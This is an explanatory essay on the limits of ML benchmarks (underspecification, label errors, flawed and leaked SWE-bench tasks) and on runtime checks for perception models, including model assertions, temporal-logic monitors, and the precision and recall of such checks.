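Two models can have the same score and still fail on different inputs. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), 800 with a chest drain and 200 without. One model relies on the drain and finds 760 of the cases with a drain but only 110 of those without. Another recognises the collapsed lung itself and finds 696 and 174. Both find 870 cases, a recall of 87%. In an emergency department, where patients have no drain yet, the first model would find 55% of cases and the second would find 87%.

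*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Training usually begins from random numbers, and a different random start may be enough to produce a model that relies on different features. In the paper's examples from image recognition, medicine and language processing, models that had scored equally well behaved differently once the data changed.

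Retraining carries the same risk. Even if the new model matches the old score, the developer still has to test it on data on which the possible behaviours would produce different results, such as pneumothorax cases without chest drains.

Scores can also fall when the new data closely resemble the old. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using a process meant to match the original one. Existing models lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images. These drops are much larger than sampling error would produce.

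Models that did better on the old test images also did better on the new ones, and by a wider margin. This is evidence against one possible cause of the lower accuracy on the new images, that years of reuse had left models tuned to the old ones. If that were the cause, the newest models should have gained little on the new images. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that the models could not cope with even this small change. Their result supports using a benchmark to compare models, but it shows why a hospital or carmaker shouldn't expect the published accuracy on its own data.

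### Wrong labels in the test set

Benchmark accuracy measures how often a model's predictions match the recorded labels. If a label is wrong, a correct prediction counts as an error, and a prediction that repeats the labeling mistake counts as correct.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five people reviewed each one. For two of the largest datasets, they reviewed only a random sample. The reviewers judged about half of the flagged labels to be wrong. On average, at least 3.3% of a dataset's labels were wrong, from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% in QuickDraw (sketches). The true rates may be higher, because nobody reviewed the labels that the algorithm didn't flag.

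Reviewers rejected the labels on 2,916 of the 50,000 ImageNet images used for testing, or 5.8%. For 1,428 of these images, most reviewers agreed on one different label. A model that classified all 1,428 correctly would lose nearly 2.9 percentage points of accuracy. For the rest, reviewers saw both the labeled object and the alternative, saw neither, or could not agree, so there was no single right answer to score.

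Even a low rate of wrong labels makes a model's rare errors hard to measure. Northcutt and colleagues found 15 wrong labels among MNIST's 10,000 test images, so a model that classified every image correctly would appear to have an error rate of 0.15%. That is five times the 0.03% upper bound (at 95% confidence) that the rule of three gives for a perfect score on 10,000 images. To verify very low error rates, developers need labels that are more accurate than the model.

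Correcting the labels did not change the order of the models that Northcutt and colleagues compared on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. However, larger models were more likely than smaller ones to reproduce the wrong labels, apparently because they had learned the same systematic mistakes from the training data. The researchers then increased the share of originally mislabelled images in the test set and scored the models against the corrected labels. When that share had risen by 6% on ImageNet, the small network ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50. The changed test set was artificial, but the labels that companies and hospitals collect are often worse than those in a well-known benchmark. A team with such labels could choose the wrong model and would be unable to tell unless it corrected them.

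Careful review reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real problem reports in open-source software. A language model writes a change to the code, and automated tests, which serve as the label, determine whether it is correct. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove faulty ones. By February 2026, the best score had risen only six points in six months, to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

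An accuracy score does not show how many of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that one of the company's models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The share among all 500 tasks in the benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose ones that o3 did not solve reliably, but the 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark. If models cannot legitimately solve these, the highest fair score is about 84%, not far above what the best model had achieved.

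Most of the flawed tests required something that the task description had left out. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a program that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another, the tests covered three faults, although the task as described was to fix only one.

OpenAI also found an error that raises scores. The tasks and their solutions are public, so models can encounter them in training. With some prompting, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reproduced details of particular tasks or their solutions from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, and in at least one of them its written reasoning included knowledge of a later software release. Flawed tests lower scores and leaked solutions raise them, so the final percentage could look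 plausible while both problems were present.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed, the company later audited that benchmark too and found that about 30% of its 731 public tasks had faults that could distort the results.

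## How does a model assertion work?

A model assertion is a function that takes recent inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score. The score is 0 when the assertion does not fire, and a higher score means a worse suspected error. Computing the score requires no labels, unlike measuring benchmark accuracy. Kang and colleagues presented the idea at a workshop in 2018 and developed it in their 2020 paper.

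A developer who only wants a yes-or-no answer can write a function that returns 1 or 0. When the scores are graded, only their order matters. A frame with a score of 4 should come before a frame with a score of 2 in a reviewer's queue, but it isn't necessarily twice as bad, and the score is not a probability of error. Assertions are easier to write this way because developers don't have to calibrate the scores against real errors, but they can't directly compare scores from different assertions. Three flickering cars and three disagreements between sensors may both give a score of 3, although one problem could be far more serious.

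Kang and colleagues wrote a software library called OMG to run assertions. A developer registers a function with the library, and the application passes each input and output to OMG after the model runs. OMG then runs every registered function and records the errors. It doesn't use the model's internals, so developers can keep an assertion when they replace the model. They can also run the assertion on labels drawn by people, which several groups the researchers spoke to wanted to do.

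### Comparing a camera with lidar

A self-driving car may use one detector for camera images and another for lidar data. Contacts at an autonomous vehicle company told Kang and colleagues that the two sometimes disagree. In plain pseudocode, a check for such disagreements looks like this:

```
failures = 0
for each lidar box:
    work out where the box would appear in the camera image
    if it overlaps none of the camera boxes:
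        add 1 to failures
the severity score is failures
```

The first step inside the loop is necessary because lidar boxes are three-dimensional and camera boxes are flat. Suppose the lidar detector finds a car ahead, a van on the left and a car on the right, while the camera detector finds only the car ahead and the van. The lidar box for the car on the right doesn't overlap any camera box, so the severity score is 1. If the camera detector had found nothing, the score would be 3.

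A score above 0 means that at least one detector is wrong, but it does not identify which one. In an example the researchers published, the camera detector had missed a car and the lidar detector had drawn too large a box around a truck.

The details of the code affect which errors it can find. The loop only goes through the lidar boxes, so a car that the camera detector finds and the lidar detector misses adds nothing to the score. A second loop over the camera boxes would count it. The developer also has to skip lidar boxes outside the camera's field of view, or every car the lidar detects behind the vehicle will count as a disagreement. If both detectors miss the same car, neither loop can count it.

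### Consistency assertions

Many useful checks compare several outputs that refer to the same thing, such as one car in successive frames. Kang and colleagues call these consistency assertions and provide a shorter way to write them. The developer supplies two functions and a number:

- The identifier function, Id, takes an output and returns a name or number for the thing it refers to.
- The attributes function, Attrs, returns the properties that should stay the same for that thing.
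- The time threshold, T, is a number of seconds. Nothing should appear or disappear for less than this time.

OMG generates the assertions from these. It checks that all outputs with the same identifier have the same attributes. By default, it also allows each identifier at most one transition (an appearance or disappearance) in any period of T seconds.

The researchers illustrate attributes with an example from a laboratory that studies bias in television news. It had collected more than ten years of broadcasts and used separate models to identify each face and classify its gender and hair colour, but it could only look for errors by hand. The identifier is the person's name, and the attributes are gender and hair colour. If the models give a presenter black hair in most frames and blond hair in one, the assertion fires and OMG proposes the most common value, black, as the correction.

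Traffic camera footage doesn't come with an identifier for each car, and the number plates may be unreadable, so the identifier function has to number each new box and give the same number to the matching box in the next frame. To find flicker, it must also recognise a car after a gap, so it compares each box with those in several earlier frames. Stanford DAWN's sketch of a flicker check looks back over about ten frames. If the function gave the returning car a new number, OMG would record one car leaving and another arriving, each with a single permitted transition.

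Suppose the camera records 30 frames a second and T is one second. Car 17 has been in view for some time when the detector misses it for one frame and later gives it the wrong class. The bracketed numbers are the pixel positions of the box's left, top, right and bottom edges.

| Frame | Detector's output for car 17 | Transitions in the last second | Output after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car (400, 298, 478, 347) | 0 | Unchanged |
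| 2 | Car (412, 300, 492, 350) | 0 | Unchanged |
| 3 | None | 1 | Car (424, 302, 506, 353) |
| 4 | Car (436, 304, 520, 356) | 2 | Unchanged |
| 5 | Truck (448, 306, 534, 359) | 2 | Car, same box |

The assertion allows a single disappearance, since the car may really have gone, so it does not fire at frame 3. It fires at frame 4, when the car's return makes two transitions within a fifteenth of a second.

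OMG can't determine where the missing box should be, so the developer has to supply a function that does. In the example, the function averages the boxes in frames 2 and 4, so the left edge becomes (412 + 436)/2 = 424. The class in frame 5 is simpler to correct. Three of the four boxes are labeled "car" and one is labeled "truck", so OMG proposes "car". Developers can retrain the detector on these corrected outputs as weak labels.

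A correction is a guess and can be wrong. If a lamp post hid the car in frame 3, the detector was right to report nothing, and the correction adds a box around the lamp post. The most common class can also be wrong, so if the vehicle is a truck and the detector recognised it only in frame 5, the correction replaces the only correct label.

The developer must choose the threshold T to suit the scene. A fast car that crosses the picture in 0.8 seconds makes two genuine transitions, appearing and disappearing, within a second, so a threshold of one second would produce a false alarm. With a much shorter threshold, the assertion would miss longer gaps. A false detection that lasts one frame on an empty road also makes two transitions, and the sensible correction in that case is to remove the box.

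The flicker check also depends on the frame rate. The researchers did not use it on NuScenes, a set of driving recordings, because NuScenes has only two frames a second. At that rate, the car in the example would move about 180 pixels between frames, more than twice its own width, so a function that matches boxes by their overlap would never match the car from one frame to the next.

The same interface works for heart recordings. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that doctors diagnose from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor makes this diagnosis, but medical researchers told Kang and colleagues that neural networks sometimes switch rapidly into and out of it. To catch this, the developer uses the predicted class as the identifier and sets T to 30 seconds. The assertion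 then fires if the output changes from one class to another and back within 30 seconds, for example from "normal" to "atrial fibrillation" for 10 seconds and then back to "normal".

This rule is based on the evidence required for a diagnosis. But a heart can have a real episode shorter than 30 seconds, and the assertion would flag a model that correctly detected one.

### Four classes of assertion

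Kang and colleagues sort model assertions into four classes to help developers look for checks in other fields.

| Class | What should hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outputs from different models, sensors or views agree | Two cameras with overlapping views find the same cars |
| Domain knowledge | Outputs fit known facts about the subject | Atoms in a predicted protein interaction do not overlap |
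| Perturbation | A harmless change to the input leaves the output the same | A review stays favourable when a synonym replaces one of its words |
| Input validation | Inputs have the expected form | A yes-or-no field contains only 0 or 1 |

The categories of assertion overlap. Developers write the flicker check through the interface for consistency assertions, but it is listed under domain knowledge because it relies on the fact that cars don't vanish.

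Assertions can also use domain knowledge about what is unlikely but possible. One of the researchers' assertions, "multibox", fires when three vehicle boxes overlap heavily, because a detector sometimes reports three trucks where there is only one. A truck carrying several cars might also trigger it, even if the detector is correct.

Perturbation assertions resemble the invariance tests in CheckList, but they change live inputs rather than examples written by a tester. They take a lot of compute because the model has to run at least twice on each input.

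The code for an assertion is usually short. Kang and colleagues wrote six for their experiments, and the main part of each took between 7 lines of Python (for the television presenters) and 23 (for the heart recordings). With helper functions, such as code that measures how far two boxes overlap, the totals ranged from 28 to 60 lines. These figures exclude the OMG library and are a poor guide to the total effort, since someone who knows the subject must first notice that an error recurs and work out how to describe it.

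Kang and colleagues say that model assertions are not meant to deal with bias in a training set. To find a gap such as a lack of snow-covered cars, developers may have to examine the training data or the model's results on separate slices of the data.

### Writing rules about time

OMG accepts any Python function, but Kang and colleagues acknowledged that some rules about time are awkward to write this way and suggested that specialised languages would suit them better. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) includes one such rule, which requires a newly detected object to receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. To check this in ordinary code, the developer has to keep a clock and history for each object and update them as objects come and go. A mistake in this bookkeeping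 can make the check unreliable.

A temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. Its formulas combine simple conditions with operators such as "always", "previously" and "until". A program called a monitor evaluates the formulas on the data. Engineers often use signal temporal logic, whose formulas describe measured quantities such as speed.

Signal temporal logic is less suitable for the output of an object detector, because one frame may contain two objects and the next five. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) explain in *PerceMon* that this logic can only describe a fixed number of objects. Their monitor, PerceMon, uses a logic that can also state that a condition holds for every object in a frame, or that an object of a certain kind exists. It can compare bounding boxes and refer back to an earlier frame.

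One of their formulas closely resembles the flicker check. Write P(x) for the detector's confidence in object x. The formula then requires the following:

for every object x in the current frame, if P(x) > 0.8 and x is away from the edges of the image, then the previous frame contains an object y with y = x and P(y) > 0.7.

Here y = x means both boxes have the same identity, which a separate tracking program assigns. If the detector is confident about car 17 in frame 4 of the earlier example, the formula fails there because frame 3 contains no such car. The edge condition prevents false alarms when cars drive into view. But the formula would still flag a car when it first comes out from behind a parked van in the middle of the picture, whereas the consistency assertion permits one transition. Neither check would flag a car that the detector loses and never finds again.

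Another formula requires each box to share at least 30% of its area with the same object's box in the previous frame, so that objects don't jump across the image. In the example, the box in frame 5 shares 79% of its area with the box in frame 4.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran both formulas in a driving simulator, with scenes such as a cyclist crossing a badly lit road and a partly hidden pedestrian stepping out. They measured how long the formulas took to evaluate but did not measure how many of the violations were real detector errors. The flicker formula took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and about 540 with ten. The time grows exponentially with the number of objects a formula relates to one another, so a rule about three cars at once can take much longer than a rule about two.

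The logic of Hekmatnejad and colleagues can describe more complex relations in space, such as the requirement that every three-dimensional box contain at least one lidar point. In six frames from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, they found a cyclist whose detected class changed to pedestrian in the third frame, which violates the rule that an object must keep the same class. An engineer who considers this rule too strict can instead require the right class in at least four frames out of five.

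Researchers also checked the labels in public driving datasets as if they were a detector's output, and found labels that contradicted each other. This kind of check can improve training data, but it can't show that a type of object is missing from the dataset.

Nobody knows an efficient way to check some formulas in a language this expressive, so the researchers identified a smaller part of it that a computer can check in reasonable time. Their program also works offline, on recordings, which avoids a problem with the rule that an object must keep the same class "until it disappears". A moving car couldn't confirm that an object had obeyed this rule until the object was gone.

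For use on the road, developers can rewrite the rule to refer only to the past: if the object was in the previous frame, it has the same class now. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) restricts its monitor to rules about the past for this reason.

### Rules based on images instead of boxes

All of these formulas must refer to something definite, such as a box, a class or a distance, but some conditions don't correspond to any such output. For example, to check that a robot's gripper is holding an object, a developer would normally have to train another model to recognise "holding", and that model would make its own errors.

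*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, called the encoder, computes from an image. Similar scenes usually have embeddings close together. The engineer chooses reference images that show the condition, and the monitor measures the distance d from the current image's embedding to the nearest reference embedding. The condition holds if d is at most a threshold ε.

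The difference ε − d is the margin by which the condition holds. In the researchers' example, a robot must not grasp an object, and the reference images show the object before it is grasped. At four successive moments the distances d are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold ε is 0.409, so the margins are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and about −0.02. The smallest margin determines whether the rule "always not grasped" holds. It is negative, so the robot breaks the rule at the fourth moment, when it grasps the object. The margin is graded, like a severity score, but a lower margin is worse.

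Everything depends on the threshold. One way to set it is to try many values on labelled recordings and keep the one with the best F1 score, a single figure that combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. The other way puts recall first. For each of n recordings, the engineer notes the largest distance at which the condition was still true, and sorts these values from smallest to largest. The threshold is the k-th value, where

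k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up,

and α is the acceptable rate of failure. With 99 recordings and α = 0.1, k is 90. If a new recording comes from the same source as the old ones, there is at least a 90% chance that the monitor will recognise the condition throughout.

In a simulated driving task, switching from the F1 threshold to the second kind raised recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. This trade-off is reasonable if a missed event does more harm than a false alarm.

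Kapoor and colleagues also tried the method on five recordings of real robots. Its average F1 score was 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. But five recordings are very few, and Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024, so a current model might do much better. The method put the stages of the task in the right order in four of the recordings and failed on the other, in which different stages had similar embeddings. It also did poorly on a simulated task in which a robot sorts coloured blocks, with an F1 score of 0.593.

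These rules are harder to understand than those a developer writes for boxes. An engineer can use a count of three disagreements between sensors to decide where to look, but not a distance of 0.427. The encoder is also a learned model, and its systematic errors carry over to the monitor.

Hoxha and colleagues note that embedding temporal logic offers no certified bound on how well a whole rule holds. Their own monitor uses a network to estimate from images the margins for a set of basic rules. It then subtracts a safety allowance, calculated on separate recordings, so that the estimate is too optimistic at most 10% of the time. The operator can combine the basic rules with "and" and "or" and later change the combination without retraining the network.

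The test used 567 real traffic scenes from Waymo's public data. The network received small overhead pictures drawn from the vehicles' recorded positions rather than camera images. The bounds were correct more than 90% of the time for every rule tested.

The guarantee makes the monitor cautious. One rule for changing lanes requires enough space in front and on both sides. This rule was satisfied at practically every moment of the test, but the better of two versions of the monitor could certify it only 77% of the time. That figure is for a guarantee that applies to one randomly chosen moment in a scene. When the guarantee had to hold throughout the scene, the best figure fell to 43%. Both guarantees depend on new scenes resembling those used for calibration, which can stop being true under distribution shift.

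### Can the checks keep up with a moving car?

As of 2020, Kang and colleagues had not thoroughly tested how assertions affect systems that must react in real time. They warned that the extra computation might be a problem in a self-driving car, although developers could still run the checks on stored data.

*SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) tested a monitor on public roads. The monitor evaluates formulas in signal temporal logic, which can include probabilities. For example, a formula can require a 99% probability that the car will avoid a collision during the next ten seconds.

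In an earlier simulator test, the car reached a crowded intersection and stayed within its fixed limit for drifting sideways in the lane. Because the pedestrians' movements were uncertain, SENTIL estimated only a 94% probability of avoiding a collision, and the car slowed down.

For the road test, the researchers installed SENTIL on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that costs about $55, and put it in the boot of an autonomous vehicle. The vehicle drove 87 km in two hours, in towns and on highways. SENTIL checked 60 specifications on things like lane keeping, following distance and the probability of a collision. New data arrived 85 times a second, so it had 11.76 milliseconds to evaluate all 60 before the next set.

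It met this deadline in all 612,000 cycles. The average cycle took 9.57 milliseconds and the slowest took 11.09. At 44 mph, the speed of Uber's car when it first detected the pedestrian in Tempe, a vehicle travels about 22 cm during the slowest cycle.

The result shows that a cheap computer can run a useful number of temporal checks in a moving car. However, the average cycle used 81% of the available time, so the same computer could not have handled many more specifications of this kind. SENTIL received information that other software had already extracted, such as detected objects and summaries of the lidar data, so the 11 milliseconds do not include the time the detectors took to process the raw images.

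The monitor recorded 23 violations during the drive. In three of them, the estimated probability of avoiding a collision fell below the required level while the car merged into dense traffic. Quansah and Bonnah, who made the measurements themselves, did not report whether anyone confirmed that the violations were real. They also made an arithmetical error when comparing the monitor with another tool, writing that the other tool's 47 milliseconds exceeded the deadline by a factor of 47, when the correct factor is four.

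Some checks have to wait for evidence, which adds to the delay from computing time. The flicker check can't flag an error until the detector finds the car again, at least one frame (33 milliseconds) after losing it. The heart-rhythm check may have to wait almost 30 seconds for the predicted class to switch back. Comparing a camera with lidar requires data from only one moment, so it is better suited to braking decisions.

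## Which errors do assertions catch, and which do they miss?

A model assertion can catch an error only if the wrong output conflicts with something else, such as the next frame, another sensor or a known fact. When Kang and colleagues tested six assertions in 2020, nearly all the flags they checked marked real errors. They did not measure what share of the models' errors went unflagged, and other evidence suggests it can be large.

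### Precision in four applications

The researchers tested the assertions in four fields. The television laboratory supplied 50 hour-long news segments in which it had already analysed the faces. For traffic video, the researchers ran SSD on night-time footage of a street. For driving, they ran SSD on the camera images from the NuScenes recordings and another detector on the lidar data. For heart rhythms, they used a public collection of 8,528 short ECG recordings and a type of neural network that had outperformed cardiologists in an earlier study.

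For each assertion, they picked 50 flagged cases at random and checked by hand whether the model was wrong.

| Assertion | Fires when | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| News | Faces in the same place within a scene differ in name, gender or hair colour | 100% |
| ECG | The predicted class changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agreement | A lidar box has no matching camera box | 98% |
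| Flicker | A vehicle disappears and soon returns | 96% |
| Appear | A vehicle is present only briefly | 88% |

These figures count only the model's own mistakes. The identifier function that matches boxes between frames can fail too. Kang and colleagues found that all 50 "appear" flags contained an error of some kind, but in six of them only the matching was wrong, so retraining the detector on those six would not help.

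Estimates from only 50 cases are imprecise. For the "appear" assertion, the 95% confidence interval around 88% runs from roughly 76% to 94%. Even 50 correct flags out of 50 are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 6%, by the rule of three.

An assertion's precision also depends on how often the model is wrong, and these models made many errors. The news laboratory had supplied segments it already knew to be problematic. The detectors were also weak. Before any retraining, SSD scored 34.4 on the traffic video and 10.6 on NuScenes in mean average precision, a standard score for detectors that runs from 0 to 100.

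Suppose an assertion flags half of all errors and one in 1,000 correct outputs. If 5% of 100,000 outputs are wrong, it flags 2,500 errors and 95 correct outputs, so its precision is 96%. If the model improves until only 0.1% of outputs are wrong, the same assertion flags 50 errors and about 100 correct outputs, and its precision drops to 33%. A team that measured precision only on an early version of its model may therefore see a larger share of false alarms later than it expected.

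An earlier experiment with a similar check found many more false alarms. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) used a tracking program to follow each detected car into the next frame. If the detector returned no box that overlapped the tracked position by at least half, the check flagged a possible missed car. The paper measured the results by average precision, which summarises precision over different levels of recall and, for a rule that flags every case, amounts to the share of flags that are right. With the SSD detector, average precision was 0.44 on images from a game engine and 0.65 on KITTI.

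Many of the false alarms came from the tracker, which sometimes followed one car twice or drew its box too loosely. The researchers trained a classifier to separate real misses from false alarms, using features such as the box's size, position and overlap with other boxes. This raised average precision for SSD to 0.77 and 0.87. Kang and colleagues measured 96% for their flicker assertion with one detector, one matching function and one camera, so another team's flicker check could do much worse.

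### High-confidence errors

A simpler way to look for errors is to review the outputs with the lowest confidence scores, but this misses errors the model makes with high confidence. Kang and colleagues tested whether assertions could find these errors. For each of the three assertions they used on traffic video, they compared the confidence scores of the ten highest-scoring errors it caught with the scores of all the detector's boxes.

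Some of the errors were around the 94th percentile of confidence, meaning the detector had scored about 94% of its boxes lower. A reviewer who started with the least confident box and worked upwards would have to look through nearly the whole video before reaching them.

The researchers selected the most confident errors, so the result does not show how common such errors are. They also tested only traffic video. A missed car has no confidence score of its own, so for the flicker assertion they used the average score of the surrounding boxes.

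Any monitor based on confidence can overlook an object that the detector missed. *TRIM* (2026) points out that the detector may produce no candidate box for such an object, so there is no low score to flag. A flicker check can still find the gap if the detector recognised the object in the frames before and after.

### How many errors go unflagged?

Kang and colleagues reported no recall for any of the models they tested. They did measure it for labels that people had drawn.

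The researchers ordered labels for 1,000 random frames of the traffic video from Scale AI, a labelling company that several makers of autonomous vehicles use. Scale returned 469 boxes. They checked every box and found that all were in the right place but 32 had the wrong class. They then ran an assertion that tracked each vehicle across frames and required its class to stay the same. It caught 4 of the 32 errors, a recall of 12.5%.

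With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 28%. The result may also be a poor guide to how well assertions work on a detector's output. A person who mistakes a van for a truck will probably do so in every frame, so the labels agree. Sampling frames at random also makes it less likely that the same vehicle appears twice. Recall could be much higher for a detector that flickers, but nobody can infer it from the 96% precision.

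The difference matters to anyone who wants to know how many errors a system makes. Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 outputs and its assertions flag 2,000 of them with 90% precision. The flags contain 1,800 real errors. The total number of errors is 1,800 divided by the recall:

- If recall is 12.5%, there are 14,400 errors, and the assertions missed 12,600.
- If recall is 75%, there are 2,400 errors, and the assertions missed 600.

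The engineers see the same 2,000 flags in both cases, but they could tell the cases apart by having people check 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged outputs. They would expect to find about 13 errors if recall is 12.5%, and probably one or none if it is 75%. Measuring a high recall precisely takes far more work. If only 600 errors remain among 998,000 unflagged outputs, people would have to check about 166,000 outputs to find 100 errors.

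Developers can also lower a check's recall, without noticing, by making it more precise. *TorchQL* (Naik, Stein and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for pedestrians that OneFormer, an image recognition model, had lost in 15,000 frames of driving video. The search began with all 4,591 frames in which the model detected a pedestrian, which included many false alarms. Keeping only neighbouring frames with different numbers of pedestrians reduced this to 3,638. The final rule returned 627 by requiring a pedestrian to be in the centre of one frame, present in the next and missing from the third.

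The final rule no longer fires when someone walks out of the picture. But it also fails to fire when the model stops detecting a pedestrian near the edge of the picture, perhaps as they step off the pavement, or detects a pedestrian in only one frame.

### Errors that stay the same

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) lists three indirect ways to find a perception system's errors: comparing its output with another source, comparing its outputs over time, and examining how the network reaches its decisions. Hand-written assertions mostly rely on the first two.

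Comparing a detector's outputs over time cannot reveal an error that is the same in every frame, such as a van always labeled a truck or a car never detected. Ramanagopal and colleagues' method has the same limit, because its tracker needs at least one detection to start from. They measured average precision only over the inconsistencies they found, so cars that the detector never detected do not lower the figure.

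A broken sensor can even make the output look more consistent. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults in which a camera's image freezes before the system combines it with other data. Every box would stay in the same place, and a flicker check would report nothing. A developer could add a check that fires when the image stops changing, but only after thinking of this kind of fault.

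### Sources that fail together

Comparing two sources can reveal an error that stays the same over time, unless both sources make it. If the sources fail independently, shared errors should be rare. Two systems that each fail on one input in 1,000 would both fail on one in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a 1984 test of this assumption on ordinary software. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program passed 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

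Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, often because the students had made the same mistake. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but at least two programs handled only one of these cases. One of them failed 231 times as a result, and another failed 37 times, always on tests that the first also failed.

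Comparing the programs' results might still have exposed some of the joint failures, because two programs could fail the same test with different wrong answers. Each program had to produce 241 results per test, and Knight and Leveson counted any wrong result as a failure. They cautioned that they had studied only one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Supporters of running several versions objected that versions can fail independently if developers follow best practice. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that some critics had misdescribed their work.

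Neural networks have the same problem. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found that simple networks make correlated errors when they process data from the same sensor. It warned that errors cannot be assumed to be independent even when the data come from different sources.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on NuScenes recordings containing 187,544 labelled objects and noted which detector found each one. Of these objects, 31.2% were missed by both detectors and another 31.0% by only one.

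An agreement check cannot flag the objects that both missed, so it could catch at most 31.0 out of every 62.2 missed objects, or about half. The table gives this upper limit on recall at different distances from the car. The last two columns are calculated from the researchers' figures.

| Distance | One detector misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
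| 0–10 m | 23.9% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 82% |
| 10–30 m | 34.1% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 63% |
| 30–50 m | 34.6% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 50% |
| Over 50 m | 22.6% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 28% |
| All | 31.0% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 50% |

Distance explains part of the overlap in which objects the two detectors miss, since a distant object takes up few pixels and reflects few laser pulses. But at every distance, the detectors miss more of the same objects than they would if their errors were independent, so objects must also differ in other ways that affect both sensors. Among distant pedestrians with few lidar points, both detectors missed 82%.

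The check in the previous section that loops through only the lidar boxes would do worse. It can find only objects that the camera detector misses and the lidar detector doesn't, which are 22.4% of the total, so its recall can be at most 36%.

These percentages would change with other detectors. Cao and colleagues also count an object as missed if the detector's box overlaps the labelled box too little when seen from above, so a detector found some of the "missed" objects but placed them badly. Many of the objects are also too far away to matter immediately. The nearest objects matter most for braking, and the agreement check has its highest limit for them. Even so, both detectors missed about one in 19 objects within 10 metres.

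### Errors nobody has described

Someone has to think of an error before writing an assertion for it. Kang and colleagues wrote theirs for types of error that they or their contacts had already seen in similar systems. Their experiments don't show how many other types of error those systems had.

Developers can take some rules from documents instead of from past failures. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a project that translated rules from the official highway code into logical assertions. These assertions can cover situations that a vehicle has not yet encountered. But highway codes describe how drivers should behave, not the mistakes a particular detector makes, such as overlooking a white car in snow.

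### Comparing assertions with benchmarks

Assertions and benchmarks provide different information, and their weaknesses are largely in different places.

| | Benchmark | Model assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Need for labels | Every test input needs one | None to run, but people must check samples to measure precision and recall |
| Coverage of live data | None, only a fixed test set | Every output that the check examines |
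| Error rate | Yes, for data like the test set | No, unless recall is known |
| Comparison between models | Fair, on the same inputs and labels | Unreliable, because recall may differ |
| High-confidence errors | Counted if the test set contains them | Found if they break a rule |
| Guidance for repair | Little, unless developers examine slices | A list of cases with the same kind of error |

A team that relies only on a benchmark can overlook an error that is easy to find with a few lines of code. Naik and colleagues note that most numerical scores changed little when a model lost a pedestrian for a frame, and that even the best models did this. Labels may not reveal the error on their own. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) explains that boxes and classes are enough to calculate a detector's accuracy, but finding every inconsistency also requires knowing which boxes in different images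 show the same object.

A team that relies only on assertions can choose the wrong model. Suppose a car is visible for 100 frames. Detector A finds it at once but loses it in ten separate frames, while detector B misses it for the first ten frames and then never loses it. Both are right in 90 frames, so their accuracy is the same. The flicker check fires ten times for A and never for B, although B may be more dangerous. If the car is pulling out of a driveway, as in an example from Ramanagopal and colleagues, a detection ten frames late may come after the collision. A third detector that never found the car would also produce no flags, and the team would need labels to discover that its accuracy was zero.

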